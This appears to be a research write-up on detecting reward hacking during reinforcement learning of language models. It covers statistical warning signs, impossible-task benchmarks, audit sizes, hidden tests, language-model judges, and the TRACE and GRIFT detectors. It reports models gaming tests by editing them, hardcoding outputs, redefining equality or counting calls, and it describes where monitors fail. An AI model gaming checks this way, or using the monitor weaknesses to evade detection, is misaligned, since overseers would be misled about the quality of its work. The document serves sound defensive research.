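A prompt's predicted pass rate at the next checkpoint is its starting rate plus the usual gain for prompts that start at that rate. The best source of usual gains is an earlier run of the same model in which someone checked the accepted answers. Without such a run, gains from other environments in the current run can be used, but an exploit that works in every environment would then count as part of the usual gain.

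Choosing prompts and measuring them with the same rollouts creates false gains. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 has no successes in 64 attempts 27% of the time, but it averages 1.3 successes in the next 64. A bin of prompts chosen for having no successes will therefore seem to improve even without training. To avoid this, the first checkpoint needs 128 rollouts per prompt, with 64 to sort the prompts into bins and 64 to measure each bin's starting pass rate. Yang took the same precaution on a smaller scale, choosing problems with four of eight samples and scoring them on the other four.

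Measurements will always differ somewhat from predictions. Five kinds of difference deserve a closer look, though each can have a harmless cause.

### Hard prompts that jump together

If a prompt goes from no successes in 64 attempts to a pass rate of 95%, its log-odds have almost certainly risen by about 6 or more. Kim and colleagues' data imply a gain of about 1.6 for questions with starting pass rates between a quarter and a half. A gain of that size would raise a pass rate of 4.6% to only 19%.

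One such prompt could have many causes, but dozens in the same interval are more suspicious, because real progress should reach hard prompts at different times. Under the large-group GRPO equation, a prompt with an initial pass rate of 0.001 takes about three times as long to reach 0.5 as one that starts at 0.01, though both will often have no successes in 64 attempts. The gap is wider with groups of eight. An exploit that works on every prompt removes these differences in timing, because every pass rate is then at least as high as the exploit's share of the rollouts.

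Models also seem to learn to solve few such prompts through ordinary training. Yang compared 20 released models with their base models on four test sets. Solving problems where the base model had finished all eight attempts and got each one wrong added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any test set. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and that result held up for just 3.5% of them after more sampling or a reading of the answers.

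Learning the answer format can produce the same jump, and may have done so for some of the problems Chen and colleagues tracked. If the verifier reads only boxed answers, the pass rate on every prompt the model can solve jumps from zero when the model starts using the box. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that answer extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. Regrading the saved responses from the first checkpoint with a more lenient extractor would test for this.

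A drop in truncated answers can also look like a breakthrough. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the base models at a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 0.68 on these problems and the base models scored 0.44, but the base models scored 0.80 with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Rerunning the first checkpoint with a longer limit would expose this kind of jump.

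A jump that survives both checks may still be legitimate, because the model may have learned a method that solves a whole family of problems. Rewards alone can't show whether it has, so someone has to read the answers.

### A split that follows the checker

Training sets often combine several verifiers, prompt templates and task environments. These should have little effect on how fast the model improves on prompts that start out equally hard. If one of them has a large effect, something about it needs explaining.

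In an invented example with 1,200 mathematics prompts, a string matcher scores half of them by comparing the final answer with a stored one, and a language-model judge scores the other half. The bins use the first 64 starting rollouts.

| Successes in 64 at the start | Prompts: matcher | Prompts: judge | Later pass rate: matcher | Later pass rate: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
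| 1–12 | 150 | 150 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 13–44 | 200 | 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 45–64 | 150 | 50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The judge's prompts were much harder to begin with, so the overall averages at the second checkpoint, 0.54 for the matcher and 0.58 for the judge, understate the gap between the two checkers. Weighting each bin by its share of all 1,200 prompts gives 0.41 for the matcher and 0.65 for the judge, and nearly all of that gap comes from the two hardest bins. If the other 64 starting rollouts give the hardest bin the same average pass rate, 0.5%, under both checkers, then unequal starting rates can't explain the gap.

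Chance can't either. Say that 134 of the 400 prompts in the hardest bin now have pass rates above 0.9, and that the judge scores 132 of them. Shuffling the checker labels within the bin would give the judge about 100 of the 134, with a standard deviation of about 4. (If many prompts share a template, the shuffle should move whole templates, because their prompts may rise and fall together.)

The pattern fits either an exploit that the model uses mostly on hard prompts or a strict matcher. Equal starting pass rates mean equal difficulty only if both checkers are equally accurate. If the matcher rejects every correct answer to a prompt, that prompt's pass rate will stay at zero, as it would with a wrong answer key. The error rates in *Checking the Checkers* make either explanation plausible. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while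 a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. On general science questions, rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

An easy next step is to run both checkers on both sets of answers. If the matcher rejects most of the answers the judge newly accepted, a person should read a sample of the disagreements.

The comparison is stronger when the tasks are identical and only the checker differs, as in Zhang's experiment with weak and strong test suites for the same Python problems. Zhang also scored each task's tests for leakiness before training. The rank correlation between these scores and the amount of wrongly rewarded code during training was 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. A split by checker can therefore be predictable before the run starts, at least with small models and short programs.

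### Groups that vary more than they should

Suppose one checkpoint attempts the same prompt in six separate groups of eight, and the verifier accepts 8, 0, 8, 7, 0 and 8 rollouts. The overall share is 31/48, or 0.65. If every rollout had an independent 65% chance of passing, a group would almost never have no successes, let alone twice. The usual statistic for m groups is

$$X^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{(k_j - G\hat p)^2}{G\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

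where k_j is the number of successes in group j and p̂ is the overall share. It should be about m − 1, which is 5 here, and a value above 11 would be significant at the 5% level. These groups give 44. For pass rates near 0 or 1, where the standard threshold is unreliable, shuffling the 48 rewards among the six groups gives an exact test.

Something that affects whole groups must cause this excess. For example, if the rollouts in a group share a working directory, one rollout that overwrites the tests could make the other seven pass. Random verifier errors don't cause the excess, because they change p but leave the rewards binomial.

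A shared tool failure is probably the more common explanation. If the test server was down for the two groups with no successes, the prompt's real record is 31 out of 32. Timestamps and machine identifiers should show whether other prompts failed at the same time. The groups must also come from the same model version, because training between them would change p.

Correlations across a whole training set can't replace repeated groups. *Checking the Checkers* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for checker failures across eight rollouts, but says shared prompt difficulty may explain part of it. For rewards, difficulty alone can produce a correlation that high. If pass rates follow a Beta(0.27, 0.57) distribution, the rewards of two rollouts on the same prompt have a correlation of 1/(0.27 + 0.57 + 1), or 0.54, even if rollouts are independent given the pass rate.

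### Acceptance on impossible tasks

If no correct answer can pass, every accepted answer is wrong, and the pass rate directly measures how often the model gets wrong answers accepted. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks by changing the tests in two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In one version they changed one expected output to contradict the written specification, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests.

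GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with an altered output and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with an altered output. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, redefined the equality operator so that every comparison succeeded, or counted function calls to return different results for the same input.

These figures depend heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, letting it stop and flag the task for a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%. A low rate under one prompt therefore doesn't mean the model can't find the exploit.

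A model could pass one of these tasks without cheating if the task wasn't actually impossible. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to change the tests, then ran the benchmark's original solution and an empty one against the new tests. On SWE-bench, at least one of the two solutions passed 8.8% of the tasks with altered outputs and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, so the researchers removed those tasks. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench, which lacks standard solutions. Without such a check, a model that never cheats could appear to do so on several percent of tasks.

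Impossible tasks can also enter a training set by accident. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found that nine of 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems were ambiguous, with tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules. OpenAI's Codex agent hardcoded test cases on four of the nine and on only one of the other 145. Gabor and colleagues consider it arguably desirable to correct a wrong test, even when the instructions forbid it.

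A team can add impossible tasks to its fixed panel without changing the training set. The rewards on these tasks should never reach the optimiser, because any reward earned on an impossible task would reinforce an exploit.

### Two clusters among accepted answers

All accepted answers get the same reward, so a reward histogram never shows this departure. Seeing it requires measuring something else about the answers, such as the method they use, how much reasoning they needed, or how many hidden tests they pass. For instance, if most accepted programs pass all ten hidden tests and a separate cluster passes only two or three, that cluster probably contains programs written to fit the visible tests.

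Two clusters can also come from two valid methods, such as algebra and exhaustive search, or from a mix of easy and hard problems, since easy ones need less reasoning. Comparing accepted answers to the same prompt removes the effect of difficulty but leaves differences in method.

### What the training record cannot distinguish

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, no analysis of the rewards can replace these outside checks. This holds even with a training record that contains every prompt, response and reward, along with the model's weights, probabilities and gradients, and lacks only information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.

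Let R(x, y) be the verifier's verdict on response y to prompt x, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. The verdicts are then compatible with every assignment of correctness in the set

$$\mathcal{C}_R = \{\,c : c(x,y) \le R(x,y) \text{ for all } x, y\,\}$$

Rejected answers are wrong under all of these assignments, and each accepted answer can be either right or wrong.

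The result on detection follows from comparing two training runs that use the same random numbers. Every accepted answer is correct in one run, and some are wrong in the other. Both runs start with the same weights, so they draw the same prompt and sample the same response. The verifier then gives the same reward, and the optimiser makes the same update. The same holds at every later step, so the two runs produce identical records. Any alarm computed from the record therefore goes off equally often in both, which makes its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate.

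Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help to find them. Take any assignment c₁ with both correct and incorrect accepted answers, and swap them:

$$c_2 = R - c_1$$

Both assignments contain errors and produce the same record, but they differ on every accepted answer. Any conclusion a monitor reaches about one of these answers is therefore wrong under exactly one assignment. Its error probabilities under the two assignments add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

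Because of the same swap, a controller that adjusts training using only the record cannot be guaranteed to make accepted errors less likely without also making correct answers less likely. Under c₁, one set of answers must become less likely and the other must not, while under c₂ these requirements are reversed, so no update can satisfy both. This also applies to a KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves but not whether it moves towards right or wrong answers.

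Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. A histogram of rewards from this run would look as if the model had almost completely mastered the task.

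### How outside knowledge gets past the proof

The proof allows every assignment in the set, including absurd ones in which "12" is a wrong answer to 7 + 5, or a program that prints memorised test outputs is a correct sorting algorithm. An investigator who reads the answers can reject these immediately, as Moya and colleagues acknowledge. Their result rules out a guarantee that holds for every assignment, and it no longer applies if knowledge of the task excludes the assignments that the proof compares.

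The proof also keeps the starting model fixed while changing which answers are correct. Real language models learned from text written by people who knew some arithmetic and programming, so their probabilities already carry information about which answers are correct. Using that information is reasonable, but it comes from pretraining, not the verifier.

The record becomes useful again when combined with outside knowledge. It shows which answers the model gives, though by itself it gives no reason to change one's mind about which answers would be correct. For example, someone who already knows that programs printing memorised outputs are wrong can learn from the record that the model now writes them on half of its attempts.

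Interpreting each of the five departures requires an assumption from outside the rewards. A simultaneous jump is suspicious only if pass rates on hard prompts would rise at different times under honest learning. A split by checker is suspicious only if the prompts really were equally hard. Excess variation between groups implies a shared cause only if the rollouts should have been independent, and clusters of effort matter only if correct solutions take work. Impossible tasks need the weakest assumption, because someone built them so that no honest answer could pass.

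A departure should raise less suspicion the more often it has innocent causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of runs contain an exploit, and that a mass jump from zero occurs in 40% of those runs and 2% of clean ones. A jump then raises the probability of an exploit from 10% to 69%. If the model is still learning its answer format and 20% of clean runs show such a jump, the same jump raises the probability to only 18%.

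### How many answers to audit

In an audit, someone with a reliable way of judging correctness examines a random sample of accepted answers. If a share q of accepted answers are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among n independently drawn answers is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
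|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, auditing 59 of them is usually enough to find an error. If all 59 are correct, the error rate is probably below 5%. This doesn't rule out rarer errors, since 59 audits would miss an error rate of 1% more than half the time.

Unexpected patterns in the rewards can show where to look for errors. Suppose one checker accepts a tenth of all accepted answers, and half of those are wrong, while every other accepted answer is correct. The overall error rate is 5%, so it takes 59 audits of randomly chosen accepted answers to have a 95% chance of finding an error. Five audits of answers accepted by that checker would have a 97% chance.

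Auditors make mistakes too. If they miss a fifth of the errors, 74 audits are needed instead of 59. If they wrongly reject 1% of correct answers, a run with no errors still has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 audits, so a single alarm calls for a second opinion.

The formula also assumes that answers are independent, but answers to the same prompt often share a mistake. Zhang's audit of 2,821 programs found an error share of 48%, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5% that allows for programs from the same task failing together. About 66 independent programs would give an interval that wide. An auditor therefore learns more by sampling one accepted answer from each of many prompts than many answers from a few.

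Someone also has to decide what counts as correct. If the prompt leaks the right answer and the model copies it, an auditor who checks only the final answer will approve it. *Checking the Checkers* makes a similar point about a correct answer reached through flawed steps, which is an error only if the task was meant to reward valid reasoning.

Audits can improve training as well as monitor it. Moya and colleagues used audit labels to push the model away from known errors, adjusting each update so that it wouldn't slow the growth in acceptance. In the digit task, correctness rose from 2.2% under ordinary GRPO to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The audit labels in this small task were always right, which is hard to arrange for long proofs or large programs.

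Some audits don't need a person. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) changes the meaning of a known correct answer, so any acceptance of the changed answer is certainly an error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* also tests verifiers with known wrong answers. A buggy mathematics checker accepted 83% of them, often because the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer, while a strict checker accepted none. These tests find flaws in the verifier before training, but they don't show whether the model exploits them.

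### Hidden tests and language-model judges

For code, a second set of tests is the most obvious outside check. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents a folder with the problem, a test script and most of the test cases, all of which the agents could read and edit. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

Across Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, nine submissions to the 145 unambiguous problems passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Only two were clear exploits. Three used heuristics that worked on many test cases but not in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each of these four failed just one hidden test, so the number of failures may help separate honest mistakes from exploits.

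Hidden tests also missed some errors. Claude Code passed the visible tests on about 70 of the unambiguous problems, and nine of those submissions were flawed. The hidden tests caught six, but the other three were heuristics that passed every test because the hidden cases came from the same poorly varied collection as the visible ones. New tests written by someone else would probably have been a better check.

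Gabor and colleagues found language-model judges more effective. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known exploit. But their tables show only four clear exploits by Codex and Claude Code on those problems, and a judge with a miss rate of up to 53% could plausibly catch all four. People reviewed 27 submissions, mostly ones that an automated method had flagged, so the count may not include exploits that every method missed.

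Judges do worse on larger programs. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Checking the Checkers* cites a result that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes. It also cites a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A judge that was reliable early in training may therefore need testing again later.

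### Measuring reasoning effort with TRACE

An exploit often takes less work than an honest solution. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use this difference to detect exploits. Their method, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately. For mathematics, they sample five answers at each point and calculate the share that the verifier accepts. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this share against the percentage of reasoning kept. A model that has found a shortcut can earn the reward even when its reasoning is cut off early, so its score is high. TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the average for the model before training.

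They tested it with planted loopholes. In one, the right answer to each math problem appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. To label when the model exploited the disguised answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem.

When only about a quarter of the training problems contained the disguised answer, TRACE soon reached an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are exploits with the share of exploits that the method flags, and 1 is perfect. Once exploitation began, TRACE's scores for exploiting and honest responses split into two clusters. Another language model, given examples from both clusters, identified that the problem numbers contained the answers. On code with a loophole in every training prompt, TRACE reached an F1 of about 0.6, while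 a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning stayed below 0.1.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) later reported weaker results for TRACE. Its F1 was about 0.6 on code and on multiple-choice logic questions, and at most 0.53 early in a mathematics run. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common the exploits were, because if 43% of responses are exploits, flagging every response also gives an F1 of 0.6.

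The paper's own method, GRIFT, clusters responses by the gradients they would produce in training. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, then inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the exploits. GRIFT scored about 0.8 on code and logic but did worse once more than 90% of responses were exploits, when the clustering tended to split the exploits instead of isolating the few honest answers.

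The impossibility result applies to both methods. TRACE uses only the model and the original verifier, and the proof covers extra queries to that verifier, so TRACE scores are the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Using those scores to detect wrong answers therefore depends entirely on the assumption that honest answers need more reasoning. GRIFT's gradients are also part of the record, and its outside information comes from the inspected examples.

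The effort assumption fails in predictable ways. On multiple-choice questions, a model may settle on an answer early and write the reasoning afterwards. A model that writes long explanations for easy problems gets a high TRACE score without cheating, and Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring how much this raises scores on problems known to have no loophole. If the untrained model already exploits some prompts, the threshold starts too high. TRACE also can't score a response with no written reasoning, and their smallest model exploited one of the code loopholes without writing any. They expect that penalising high scores during training would teach the model to delay its shortcut until the end of its reasoning, but they haven't tested this.
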